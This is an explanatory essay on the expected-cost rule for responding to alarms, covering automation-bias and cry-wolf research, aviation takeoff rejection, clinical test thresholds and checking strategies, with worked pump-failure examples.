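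One type of monitor did reduce losses in three of six tests with a robot that the researchers had deliberately made less reliable. The largest reduction was 0.043 resets per task, when 34% of attempts failed. The extra loss from alarms also fell to between a third and a thirteenth of its previous level when the robot backed away and tried again instead of resetting. But for the two more reliable robots, the researchers could not show that any monitor was better than none with either remedy.

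### Alarms that come too late

A remedy can also become less effective as a failure develops, so an operator who waits to be surer may lose the chance to prevent the failure. Suppose stopping the pump prevents 70% of failures when the first warning sounds, but only 20% an hour later. The threshold then rises from 8.5% to 29%. If the probability of failure rises from 10% to 25% over the same hour, the operator should stop the pump at the first warning but not an hour later, even though failure is then more likely.

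Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues measured how long robots could still recover. They saved each attempt at regular intervals, restarted it many times from each saved point, and looked for the last point with an estimated success rate of at least 50%. Of one robot's 66 failed attempts, 14 had such a point if the robot just continued, and 34 did if it could also back away and try again. Whether a failure was preventable therefore depended on the remedy as well as on the robot's situation. But for one of the less reliable robots, adding the option to back away reduced the number of recoverable failures from 51 to 41 out of 87.

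In the 34 attempts, the last recoverable point typically came at about step 64, while the progress monitor's alarms for this robot came at step 133 on average. The alarms were late partly because of poor monitoring and partly because the chance to recover often ended early. On the robot's recoverable failures, even an alarm at a random time would have come too late about 73% of the time. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that a language-model agent needs a confidence estimate while it can still change the outcome, because a score for the final step comes too late.

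Airline pilots have a rule for when abandoning a takeoff becomes dangerous. It is based on V1, the highest speed from which the aircraft can still stop within the distance its manual allows. Above V1, the pilot should continue unless the aircraft is unsafe to fly. Stopping for a burst tyre is much more dangerous at 150 knots than at 80. *Takeoff Safety*, a set of training slides on the website of the UN's aviation agency, lists eight reasons to abandon a takeoff at low speed, including tyre failure and unusual vibration, but only two at high speed: an engine failure or fire, and an aircraft that is unsafe or unable to fly.

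van Es (2010), in *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?*, examined 135 accidents and serious incidents in which pilots began to stop after V1. In 90% of them, the aircraft did not stop on the runway. The sample leaves out late stops that ended safely, so it does not show how often stopping after V1 leads to an accident. But it does show that many of these pilots chose the wrong remedy. Of the cases from 1994 to 2008, van Es judged that 44% of the takeoffs should have continued and 32% were right to stop, with the rest unclear.

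At Frankfurt in 1993, a bird entered an engine of a Boeing 747 that was about to lift off. The captain, who had seen two birds, believed that two engines were damaged and tried to stop at 177 knots. The runway was too short, and the captain steered the aircraft onto soft ground to avoid hitting landing equipment.

Even a correct decision can take effect too late. An aircraft gains 3 to 6 knots each second during takeoff, so if a pilot takes three seconds to assess a problem and respond, the aircraft will be moving 9 to 18 knots faster than when the problem appeared. In 11% of the cases from 1994 to 2008, the pilot decided before V1 to stop but did not begin stopping until after it.

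## When acting on a false alarm is the right decision

Suppose the plant has reduced its false-alarm rate to 2%, and stopping the pump always prevents a failure and never causes one. The probability of failure after a warning is then 8.3%. This is above the 5% threshold, so the operator should stop the pump every time the alarm sounds, even though about 92 of every 100 stops will turn out to be unnecessary.

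Stopping the pump after each of 100 warnings costs 1,000 units. Letting it run each time would cost about 1,650, because it would fail about eight times. An operator who has only the warning to go on can't tell the 100 shifts apart, so avoiding the 92 needless stops would mean giving up the eight useful ones too.

A needless stop is a bad outcome, but the decision to stop may still have been good, because its quality depends on what the operator knew or could have found out at the time, while the outcome also depends on luck. Luck can also make a bad decision look good. With the original false-alarm rate of 5%, a warning meant only a 3.5% chance of failure. An operator who stopped the pump and found it about to fail would have saved 190 units, but stopping at that probability loses about 3 units per warning on average.

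Even ten needless stops in a row may be bad luck. If each warning has an 8.3% chance of being true, independently of the others, there is a 42% chance that all ten will be false. The chance of fifty false warnings in a row is only about 1%, so a run that long would be a good reason to doubt the 8.3% figure.

A count of commission errors cannot by itself show whether people are acting irrationally. When all warnings look alike, the best policy is to act on every warning, including the false ones, if the posterior probability of failure is above the threshold, and on none if it is below. To tell whether people who acted on 65% of false warnings did so too often or too rarely, a researcher also needs to know the costs and the posterior probability of failure.

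### The case from automation-bias research

Psychologists who study automation have a serious objection to this defence of the operator. People usually have other evidence besides the warning, and the warning may be why they don't look at it. *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998) defines the bias as omission and commission errors that result from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The fault lies in how people reach the decision, so an operator could be guilty of it even when the warning was true.

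The best-known evidence comes from a 1992 study of simulated engine fires, described in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026). An automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down an engine that was not on fire. Although other cockpit indicators contradicted the advice, 75% of the pilots shut it down, compared with 25% of those using a traditional checklist.

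Mosier, Skitka and colleagues later gave pilots of aircraft with electronic displays a false engine-fire warning. *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (Aviation Today, 2000) reports that the researchers had reminded the pilots of five other signs of an engine fire. None of these signs was present. The pilots said afterwards that leaving the engine running would be safer in that case, so those who shut it down made a mistake by their own standard.

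The absence of all five signs is strong evidence against a fire. Even if each sign were missing in half of real fires and always missing when there was no fire, the absence of all five would divide the odds of a fire by 32, assuming the signs were independent. The true factor may be smaller, because a fire too small to produce one sign may not produce the others either.

Some of these pilots may have thought they had the evidence. In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) reports that they "remembered" several indicators that confirmed the fire and gave them as the reason for shutting down the engine. If they believed this at the time, their choice was reasonable given that belief, and they were wrong only about what they had seen. They may instead have formed the memory afterwards to explain their decision.

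### Following an aid that is usually right

Skitka's report to NASA describes five studies of how people use such aids. In one, 80 students flew eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes each. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a point on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. They knew that the aid, unlike the gauges and map, could be wrong.

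Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23% of these students followed all six. Students with the aid also missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

Yet the students with the aid did better overall than those without it, even with all their commission errors. On the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, they averaged 83.0 correct responses, and the students without it averaged 71.9. Errors on the other 12 events reduced their lead from about 11 to 5, for totals of 88.7 and 83.7.

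The students could have done better still by using the aid to notice events and the gauges to confirm them. About 6% of the aid's instructions were wrong, so a glance at a gauge was worthwhile if the loss from looking was less than 6% of the loss from a wrong response. The study did not assign values to these losses, but glances seem to have interfered little with tracking. Students without the aid had to watch the gauges and map throughout, and they kept the symbol on target about as well as the others. This supports Skitka's view that the students with the aid looked too little.

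In another study, 144 students working alone or in pairs followed an average of 3.25 out of six wrong instructions. Adding a second crew member, adding the word "Verify" to each instruction, and telling participants beforehand that they must verify made no measurable difference. Only training that explained omission and commission errors helped, lowering the average from 3.84 to 2.59.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, report similar results from a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. An aid diagnosed faults, and participants could check each diagnosis by clicking on the relevant readings. In two earlier experiments, 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. Most of them had not checked it properly, and only a minority of those who had looked at all the necessary readings still followed it.

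Manzey and colleagues suggest, based on their experiments, that commission errors can arise in three ways. People may not look at the contradictory evidence, may look at it and discount it, or may look at it without taking it in. These errors call for different remedies, because a reminder to look at a gauge will not help someone who looks at it and discounts it.

### When the evidence is in plain view

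Skitka ran three more studies to find out whether people were neglecting other evidence or discounting it. These studies showed participants both sources and stated how reliable each one was. In an aircraft scenario, 70 students imagined hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer indicated that engine 1 was on fire, while the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. The students chose which engine to turn off, and the stated reliability of each source varied between 50% and 90%.

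On a scale from −1 (always following the gauges) to +1 (always following the computer), the average score was 0.01. Participants generally chose the more reliable source. Individual scores varied, and the most common were about a third of the way towards one end or the other. But the group as a whole did not favour the computer, which suggests that the commission errors in the flight task came mainly from not looking at the gauges.

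Participants also made the same choices whether the nearest airport was close or far away, which is correct under the threshold rule. If turning off the wrong engine is equally bad whichever engine it is, the threshold is 50%, and raising the stakes does not change it.

The result was different in the other two scenarios, where one source indicated a problem that called for action and the other indicated that nothing was wrong. In a car scenario with 69 students, participants tended to stop in a safe neighbourhood even when the less reliable source indicated engine trouble. This tendency disappeared in a dangerous neighbourhood. In a nuclear-plant scenario with 61 students, about two thirds of choices were to shut down the reactor, whichever source recommended it. The preference for shutting down was stronger when an overheating reactor could release radioactivity.

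Skitka calls this an action bias and treats it as a departure from rationality, because participants sometimes followed the less reliable source. But following the more reliable source is best only when the two possible mistakes are equally bad. Stopping a car in a safe place does little harm and can save the engine, so the threshold for stopping is low. The threshold is higher in a dangerous neighbourhood because stopping is riskier there. A possible release of radioactivity lowers the threshold because failing to act could do more harm. In both scenarios, the participants' choices moved in the direction that follows from the rule.

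Shutting down the reactor can be right even when only the less reliable source indicates overheating. Suppose that source is the computer, and it is correct 80% of the time whether or not the reactor is overheating. Its warning then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. The gauges read normal and are correct 90% of the time, so their reading has a ratio of 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. If the two are independent given the reactor's true state, their combined ratio is 4/9. If overheating had a prior probability of 50%, its probability is now 4/13, or about 31%. Shutting down is then right if failing to shut down an overheating reactor is more than 2.25 times as bad as shutting down a healthy one. That is easy to believe when the public could be exposed to radiation.

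If the prior odds of overheating were instead 1 to 1,000, the odds after both readings would be about 1 to 2,250, and a shutdown would be right only if the same ratio of harms exceeded 2,250. The scenario gave no base rate, and participants probably assumed different ones. Their preference for action may have been excessive, but one cannot tell from their choices alone.

### When a commission error is a mistake

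The expected-value defence and the research on automation bias are compatible because they apply to different situations. Acting on a false warning is a mistake if the evidence the operator had already seen put the probability of failure below the threshold, or if the operator skipped a check that was worth making. Otherwise, the operator was right to act.

Suppose the pump has a pressure gauge, and a normal reading has a likelihood ratio of 0.3. An operator who hears the warning and sees a normal reading should lower the estimated probability of failure from 8.3% to 2.6%. Stopping the pump would now cost 10 units to avoid an expected loss of about 5. An operator who stopped it anyway would be giving the warning too much weight or ignoring the gauge.

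But evidence against a failure does not always justify ignoring the warning. If a normal reading had a likelihood ratio of 0.7, it would lower the probability of failure only to 5.9%, and the operator should still stop the pump. After this warning, a reading changes the decision only if its likelihood ratio is below about 0.58.

Jovchevski and colleagues make a related distinction between weak automation bias, which is following a cue without consulting accessible evidence that contradicts it, and strong automation bias, which is following the cue despite knowing about that evidence. They don't count errors as automation bias when the operator has no such evidence, and they also exclude some errors that people make under an unreasonable workload.

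Their definition of strong bias needs a further condition, because it would include an operator who sees the weak gauge reading and correctly stops the pump when the probability of failure is 5.9%. Acting despite contradictory evidence is a mistake only if that evidence lowers the probability below the threshold.

Jovchevski and colleagues also object to strong automation bias on moral grounds, arguing that deferring to a machine interferes with people's autonomy and with their duty to use their own judgement when the stakes are high. This is a reasonable worry about someone who obeys an alarm without thinking, but it does not apply to an operator who has worked out that acting is the better choice, even if that operator complies with every alarm.

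The costs matter as much as the evidence. In Skitka's aircraft scenario, the instructions warned that a pilot who turned off the wrong engine might not reach the nearest airport. If acting on a warning could do comparable harm, the threshold would be much higher. For example, if stopping the pump cost 50 units instead of 10, the threshold would be 25%, and stopping it at a failure probability of 8.3% would be wrong even with no evidence against the warning.

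In military systems, acting on a false warning can kill people on one's own side. During the 2003 Iraq War, US Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, operators followed the system's classification of these aircraft as threats even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. With lives at risk from a false alarm, the probability that the warning is true has to be high before operators fire. The known display faults were also a reason to trust the warning less. But failing to fire at a real missile could kill people too, so the threshold would still be well below certainty.

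### When checking pays

An operator who can check the pump before deciding has three choices. Suppose that a check costs 1 unit, takes no time and always reveals the pump's true state. If the probability of failure is p, the expected costs are:

- stopping at once: 10
- letting the pump run: 200p
- checking, then stopping only if the pump is failing: 1 + 10p

Checking is better than letting the pump run when 1 + 10p < 200p, which means p is above 1/190, or about 0.5%. It is better than stopping at once when 1 + 10p < 10, which means p is below 90%. The operator should therefore let the pump run when p is below about 0.5%, check when it is between 0.5% and 90%, and stop without checking when it is above 90%.

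With H and B as before, and a check that costs c, the general limits for a perfect and instant check are:

lower limit = c/B

upper limit = 1 − c/H

The range narrows as the check becomes more expensive. For the pump, the limits meet at the original threshold of 5% when the check costs 9.5 units, and checking is never worthwhile at or above that cost. A check is most valuable at the threshold because the operator has the most to lose by guessing there.

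The 8.3% warning is well inside the range. Stopping at once costs 10 units, while checking first costs about 1.8 on average. An operator who stops the pump without making an available check therefore wastes about 8 units, although stopping would have been right if no check had existed.

Checking also makes the plant's original alarm useful, even though its 3.5% PPV was too low to justify a stop. Letting the pump run after one of those warnings costs about 7 units on average, while checking it costs about 1.3. Without a warning, the probability of failure is the base rate of 0.2%, which is below the lower limit for checking, so checking every shift would cost more than it saves.

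### Checks that take time

Most checks take time, and the pump may fail before the operator finishes. Suppose that half of real failures happen during the check. Each of those costs the plant 200 units, and each one the operator catches costs 10, so the average is 105 units per real failure. The expected cost of checking is then 1 + 105p. This is lower than the expected cost of letting the pump run when p is above 1/95, or about 1%, and lower than the cost of stopping at once when p is below 9/105, or about 8.6%.

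The table compares the expected cost of each choice:

| Probability of failure | Let it run | Stop at once | Instant check | Check during which half of failures strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% (no warning yet) | 0.4 | 10 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3.5% (false-alarm rate 5%) | 7.0 | 10 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| 8.3% (false-alarm rate 2%) | 16.5 | 10 | 1.8 | 9.7 |
| 15% (false-alarm rate 1%) | 30.6 | 10 | 2.5 | 17.0 |

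When the probability of a real failure is 8.3%, the slow check is barely worth making. At 15%, the operator should stop the pump at once, even though about 85% of such warnings are false and a perfectly accurate check is available.

The upper limit falls quickly with even a little delay, while the lower limit hardly moves until most failures strike during the check:

| Share of failures that strike during the check | Probabilities at which checking pays |
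|---|---|
| None | 0.5% to 90% |
| 10% | 0.6% to 31% |
| 25% | 0.7% to 16% |
| 50% | 1% to 8.6% |
| 75% | 2.1% to 5.9% |
| 90% | Never |

The upper limit is so sensitive because a delay puts 190 units at risk to avoid a 10-unit stop. A slow check is worth the risk only when failure is unlikely. An aid that sounds earlier, leaving time to check, could therefore prevent needless stops without being more accurate.

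Mosier reports an experiment in which pilots who found conflicting information took longer, looked at more instruments and checked more of them twice. When the researchers pressed them for a quick diagnosis, they searched much less thoroughly and were less accurate. Searching less can still be right if the danger is growing, even if the diagnosis is less accurate. To say whether the pilots checked too little, we would need to know how much harm a slower diagnosis would have done.

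### Imperfect checks and medical tests

Suppose a pressure gauge reads abnormal in 73% of failing pumps and 10% of normal ones, whether or not the alarm has sounded. A normal reading then has a likelihood ratio of 0.27/0.9 = 0.3, as in the earlier example, and an abnormal reading has a ratio of 0.73/0.1 = 7.3. A normal reading lowers the probability of failure after the warning from 8.3% to 2.6%, and an abnormal one raises it to about 40%.

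Checking the gauge is useful only if one of its readings would change the decision. At a 20% probability of failure, a normal reading would lower the probability only to 7%, so the operator should stop the pump whatever the gauge shows. At 0.5%, an abnormal reading would raise it only to 3.5%, so the operator should keep the pump running in either case.

Doctors face the same choice when they can order a test before treating a patient. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* gives a rule with two limits on the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability is below the testing threshold and treats without testing if it is above the test-treatment threshold. If the probability is between the two, the doctor tests and bases the treatment decision on the result.

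de Rooij and colleagues explain that both limits follow from the ordinary treatment threshold and the test's likelihood ratios. If the test costs nothing, dividing the threshold odds by the ratio for a positive result gives the lower limit, and dividing them by the ratio for a negative result gives the upper one. For the pump, 1/19 divided by 7.3 gives a lower limit of 0.7%, and 1/19 divided by 0.3 gives an upper limit of 15%.

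*Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives formulas that also include the cost of the test and any harm it does. In the notation used here, with h for the share of failing pumps that read abnormal and f for the share of normal ones that do, they are:

lower limit = (fH + c) / (fH + hB)

upper limit = ((1 − f)H − c) / ((1 − f)H + (1 − h)B)

If looking at the gauge costs 1 unit, the limits are 2/139.7, or 1.4%, and 8/60.3, or 13%. A perfect check, with h = 1 and f = 0, gives the earlier limits of 0.5% and 90%.

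*Rational use of Xpert testing in patients with presumptive TB* applies this to a tuberculosis test in Ugandan patients with HIV. A patient whose probability of tuberculosis is only a little above the treatment threshold should have the test, because a negative result would justify withholding treatment. If the probability is above the higher test-treatment threshold, the doctor should start treatment without the test, because even a negative result would leave the probability high enough to treat.

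When a test for malaria becomes available, the right treatment decision can change. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, which concerns rural Burkina Faso, explains that the treatment threshold is low because malaria can kill young children and effective treatment is fairly cheap. Where malaria is common and no test exists, it is right to treat a child for fever alone, even though many of the children treated may not have malaria. Once a cheap rapid test is available, treating the same child without testing may be wrong.

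These limits also help determine when an operator has neglected evidence. An operator who stops the pump at 20% without checking the gauge makes a commission error, even under Skitka's narrower definition, if the warning proves false. But no gauge reading could have changed the right decision. At 8.3%, checking the gauge would cut the expected cost from 10 units to about 7, so skipping the check is a mistake even if the warning proves true.

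### Doubting an alarm more than trusting it

People seem more willing to act on an alarm that might be wrong than to ignore one that might be right. Günzler and Manzey (2013), in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, tested whether a sense of danger explains this. Participants monitored a simulated process while doing other tasks, and could check the raw data behind each cue. The cues were correct 90% of the time for one group and 10% of the time for the other. Both groups faced the same uncertainty, because always trusting the 90% cues or always rejecting the 10% cues would be wrong one time in ten.

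The group with mostly correct cues checked little, while the other group put a lot of effort into checking. The task was low-risk, and the researchers described the device neutrally as an "assistant system". Even so, the pattern was almost identical to one in an earlier study that used a riskier task and called the device an alarm system. Günzler and Manzey conclude that people have a general commission bias, a tendency to comply with automated cues regardless of how risky they think the situation is.

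The same pattern would be rational for the pump's operator. If a warning is 90% likely to be true, stopping at once wastes 10 units one time in ten, so a perfect check is worth only 1 unit. If it is 10% likely to be true, stopping is still the better choice without a check, but it wastes 10 units nine times in ten, so the check is worth 9 units. An operator who would otherwise wrongly ignore such a warning has even more reason to check, because ignoring it loses 19 units on average. The value of checking is the same at 10% and 90% only if a missed failure and a needless stop are equally bad.

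This explanation could still apply in a low-risk task, because the threshold depends only on the ratio of the harm from a missed fault to the harm from a needless response. Participants may still have thought a missed fault was worse, which would have given them more reason to check before ignoring a cue. The experiment is good evidence that the asymmetry can occur without a sense of danger, but weaker evidence that it is irrational.

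Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, came closer to testing this in 2016 because they fixed the points at stake. Their 72 students saw a blurry picture of nine digits for one second and had to decide whether it contained a 3, with the help of an automated cue. A correct answer earned 10 points, and either kind of error lost 10. They could give up 2 points to see the picture again for three seconds. Some students were told that the task was cancer screening with an alarm system, and others that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid.

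Describing the task as cancer screening led students to take more second looks, but mainly when their system was prone to false alarms. The points were the same under both descriptions, so students had no scoring reason to check more under the cancer description. Perceived risk can therefore matter in some conditions, which qualifies Günzler and Manzey's conclusion.

One system was right 80% of the time whether it indicated that the 3 was present or absent. Following either cue without looking again would lose an average of 4 points compared with always being right, because one answer in five would be wrong and each mistake makes a difference of 20 points. A second look was therefore equally valuable after both cues, as long as the students had no other evidence. Yet they looked again more often when the system indicated that the 3 was absent. Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that people are especially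 reluctant to miss something, even when a miss is no worse than a false alarm.

However, the students also had evidence from their first look at the picture. Someone who has clearly seen a 3 can be sure it is there, but someone who hasn't seen one in a second may have overlooked it. A second look would then be more useful when the 3 seemed absent, so checking more often in those cases could be the right decision even with equal costs.

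## How people respond, compared with the rule

When all warnings look alike and the operator can't check them, the rule is to act on every warning if the PPV is above the threshold probability and on none if it is below. Acting on only some warnings can't beat the better of these two policies. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, stopping the pump costs 10 units per warning and letting it run costs about 16.5. An operator who stopped it after a random half of the warnings would incur the average of the two, about 13.3.

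People still often respond to some warnings and not others. In probability matching, a person responds to roughly the same percentage of warnings as the percentage that are true. An operator who did this would stop the pump after 8.3% of warnings, at an average cost of 16 units, which is hardly better than never stopping it.

Another common pattern is the cry-wolf effect, in which people who have heard many false alarms respond slowly or not at all. Under the rule, this is a mistake only if the PPV is above the threshold. For example, an operator is right to ignore the pump's original alarm, which has a PPV of 3.5%.

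### Two early experiments

Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995), in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, measured how quickly people responded to warnings while doing a tracking task. Bonuses and penalties encouraged both accurate tracking and fast responses. People responded quickly when the warnings' positive predictive value (PPV) was high and mostly slowly when it was low. At middling to low PPVs, response times split into a fast group and a slow group. Getty and colleagues judged these strategies essentially optimal for the payoffs. According to Manzey and colleagues, people mostly responded quickly at PPVs of 39% and above, and shifted to slow responses at 25%, the lowest PPV tested.

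In the same year, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton tested alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time and got a different result. According to Manzey and colleagues, most participants roughly matched their response rate to the PPV. Only about 10% responded in an all-or-none way, answering every alarm at 75% or ignoring every alarm at 25%. Unusual views about how bad misses and false alarms are can't explain the matching. Someone who thinks a missed failure is terrible has a lower threshold, but still has no reason to treat identical alarms differently.

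### Alarms that participants could not check

Manzey and colleagues ran four experiments with 256 participants in all, using the simulated chemical plant described earlier, with PPVs from 10% to 90%.

In the first experiment, 56 students inspected containers of the finished product, which arrived at a rate of about six a minute. A red light indicated a fault and a green light indicated none. The students had five seconds to send each container for rework or let it pass. Meanwhile, they had to work out how much of each chemical the plant needed and order it. A correct decision about a container earned 2 points, a wrong one lost 2, and a correct order earned 1.5. Part of their pay depended on their score.

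A needless rework and a missed fault were each 4 points worse than the right choice, so the threshold was 50%. Participants practised on 100 containers, with a buzzer to mark each mistake, and the researchers then showed them the alarm's true record of hits, misses and false alarms. They therefore had everything they needed to apply the rule. By the second block of 100 containers, they had settled into these strategies:

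| PPV | Participants | Ignored at least 90% of alarms | Mixed their responses | Responded to at least 90% | Average response rate of those who mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 20% |
| 30% | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 47% |
| 50% | 12 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 66% |
| 70% | 11 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 84% |
| 90% | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | – |

The rule describes people's behavior fairly well at the two highest PPVs. Of the 21 people in those groups, 16 responded to nearly every alarm, and the other five responded to most. At PPVs of 50% or below, 16 of 35 people ignored nearly every alarm, which was the best policy for earning points. Another 16 responded to some alarms and ignored others.

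At a PPV of exactly 50%, every response rate earns the same number of points from the containers on average, so the seven people who mixed in that group lost no points by mixing. The nine who mixed at 10% and 30% did lose points. Someone who responded to 47% of alarms at a PPV of 30% would be right about 51% of the time, compared with 70% for someone who ignored them all. Over a block, the difference is about 35 points, about what 24 correct orders earn.

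Most people who mixed their responses did not strictly match their response rate to the PPV either, and tended to respond more often than that. The 30% group was the only one where the difference was clearly too small to rule out chance, and only five people in that group mixed their responses.

### Why people mix their responses

One possible explanation is that people misjudge the PPV. In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?* (2010), Wiczorek and Manzey reported that participants in this task, after the practice block, underestimated PPVs of 70% and 90%, overestimated a PPV of 10%, and estimated PPVs of 30% and 50% about correctly. The paper appears to be a further analysis of the first experiment, because its 56 participants have the same average age and the same numbers of men and women.

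These errors explain little of the mixing. Someone who believes a 10% alarm is true 20% of the time should still ignore it every time, since both figures are well below the 50% threshold. The researchers also gave participants the true figures before the scored blocks. A similar error could matter more for the pump, whose threshold is low. An operator who thought the original alarm was true 8% of the time instead of 3.5% would stop the pump after every warning and lose about 3 units each time.

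Distrust does not explain the mixing well either. Wiczorek and Manzey found that response rates correlated with people's estimates of the PPV (0.65), and that trust did not account for the correlation. Participants gave their lowest trust ratings to the alarm with a PPV of 50%, lower even than to the one with a PPV of 10%. They may have been rating how predictable the alarm was. The study measured trust with a single scale, so other kinds of trust could still matter.

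Reluctance to ignore an alarm is more plausible, because it would explain why people responded too often. In Meyer's 2001 experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, participants partly adjusted to how informative a warning was, but they kept responding to uninformative warnings until the end. These warnings were especially hard to ignore when they were built into the display participants were judging.

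A person might feel this reluctance because a missed fault seems worse than the points imply. That could justify one participant's answering nearly every alarm at a PPV of 10%, if they considered a miss at least nine times as bad as a needless rework. But it can't justify answering a fifth of the alarms. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people who answered some alarms and ignored others wanted a compromise between scoring well and taking alarms seriously. Some may also have hoped to guess which alarms were true, though the order was random.

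The ordering task gave participants a reason to respond less. In the three groups with the lowest PPVs, they averaged about 75 orders a block, or roughly 0.14 points a second. If sending a container for rework took two seconds, they lost about 0.3 points in orders each time, which raises the threshold from 50% to about 54%. At a PPV of 50%, the best policy is then to ignore every alarm.

The time lost by responding also varies, since an alarm is more disruptive in the middle of a calculation than between orders. When the PPV is close to the threshold, it can therefore make sense to respond at some moments and not at others. This doesn't justify responding to only some alarms at a PPV of 10% or 30%, where responding loses points even if it takes no time.

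### Averages that hide individuals

Some apparent matching comes from averaging people who behave very differently. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 students keep a simulated drone steady with a joystick while an aid warned of people in the drone's photographs. The aid's PPV was 70%, which the students had to learn from feedback. They could follow a warning without checking it or switch screens to look at the photographs.

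By the last quarter of the experiment, most students had settled on a consistent policy. Sixteen blindly complied with more than 90% of warnings, 15 with fewer than 10%, and only ten were in between. The group of 15 may include students who checked every warning as well as students who ignored them, because the count covers only blind compliance. The average rate of blind compliance rose from 29% in the first quarter to 54% in the last, which made the group as a whole seem to be moving towards matching.

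Averages across studies have the same problem. *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (Schuler, 2024) combined results from experiments in which people used an imperfect aid while doing another task. When the PPV rose by 10 percentage points, blind compliance rose by about 7 points and checking fell by about 5. The two rates were equal at a PPV of around 70%, which Schuler interprets as the point where people switch from checking alarms to following them.

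A group of people with different all-or-none thresholds would produce the same sloping lines, so the slopes don't show that individuals respond gradually. The 70% figure isn't a general threshold either, because the experiments had different payoffs, so the rule would set a different threshold for each, and because the figures on checking alarms came from only three articles.

### What changes when people can check

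In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 students check a container before deciding. The check was always accurate, but it took about eight seconds, during which the students could not send orders.

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. At PPVs from 10% to 70%, checking was the most common response to an alarm, and nobody in the two groups with the lowest PPVs ignored 90% of alarms. Complying without checking was the most common response only at a PPV of 90%, and even there at most five of the 16 participants did so for nearly every alarm.

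As a result, people made better decisions when the alarms were less reliable. They were right after 98% of alarms when the PPV was 10%, but after only 82% when it was 70% and 87% when it was 90%. At 90%, they would have been right more often if they had complied with every alarm without checking. Some errors may have occurred because people let containers pass while busy with orders.

Manzey and colleagues describe the frequent checking at low PPVs as a kind of over-checking. Their figures suggest that participants checked too much at a PPV of 10% but not at 30%. In the three groups with the lowest PPVs, participants sent about 14 fewer orders per block than in the first experiment, a loss of 21 points. At a PPV of 10%, ignoring every alarm would have been right 90% of the time. Checking raised this to 98%, a gain of only about 13 points. At 30%, checking raised the share of correct decisions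 from 70% to 95%, a gain of about 47 points over ignoring every alarm. The comparison is rough because it involves different students and uses the average loss for the three groups.

People were also much more willing to comply with a 90% alarm than to ignore a 10% one, even though the chance of error and the points at stake were the same. Günzler and Manzey later found the same asymmetry in the experiment described above.

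The remaining two experiments, with 60 students each, made checking more demanding in different ways. One required participants to check both temperature and pressure, which took about 14 seconds. Under the rule, a slower check is worth making over a narrower range of probabilities, so participants should have checked less often at very low and very high PPVs. They checked slightly less overall, but the pattern across PPVs hardly changed. Only three of the 60 ignored more than 80% of alarms.

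The other experiment kept the eight-second check but added a third task, in which participants opened and closed valves in a set order to replace coolant. They earned about 163 points a block from their other tasks, compared with about 92 in the second experiment, so they gave up more points for each second spent checking. Their behaviour changed in the direction the rule predicts. They complied with most alarms without checking at a PPV of 70% and ignored most at 10%, though they still checked most often at 30% and 50%. People seem to have noticed the points they lost by checking more when other work was waiting than when the check was long.

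Schuler tested a wider group of 125 students on the drone task, with 25 at each of five PPVs. A correct decision about a threat earned up to 5 points and a wrong one earned nothing, so the threshold was again 50%. In trials with a check, students scored about 4 points less on the joystick task. A perfect check is worth at most 2.5 points under these payoffs, so Schuler concluded that they should never have checked. The table shows how their responses changed from the first quarter of the experiment to the last:

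| PPV | Complied without checking | Ignored without checking | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 26% → 6% | 8% → 36% | 66% → 59% |
| 33% | 32% → 18% | 5% → 28% | 63% → 54% |
| 46% | 15% → 29% | 0% → 5% | 85% → 65% |
| 57% | 30% → 53% | 5% → 7% | 65% → 40% |
| 67% | 34% → 54% | 2% → 2% | 65% → 44% |

Four of the five groups moved towards the best policy. The 46% group instead complied more and more often, when it should have ignored the warnings. Because 46% is so close to the threshold, this mistake loses only 0.4 points per warning. All five groups were still checking at least 40% of warnings at the end.

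The size of this mistake depends on the 4-point estimate, which may be too high. It comes from comparing trials with and without checks, and students who checked often may have been worse with the joystick anyway. If a check lost a student only 2 points, it would have been worth making at PPVs between 40% and 60%, which was the case for two of the five groups.

### Responses to silence

The rule also applies when there is no warning, and participants in the first plant experiment departed from it further in that case. In the group with a base rate of 81%, a container with a green light was still faulty 59% of the time, so participants should have reworked every container whatever the light showed. Only two of the ten reworked nearly all the green-light containers. Reworking one gained about 0.7 points on average, so the clicks would have had to take about five seconds of ordering time to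 cancel the benefit.

When people could check, they became very sensitive to missed faults. At the lowest base rate, where 2% of green-lit containers were faulty, they checked almost none of them. In the next group, where 7% were faulty, they checked about 40%, although each check saved only 0.28 points on average. When they also had to do the coolant task, they checked about 9%.

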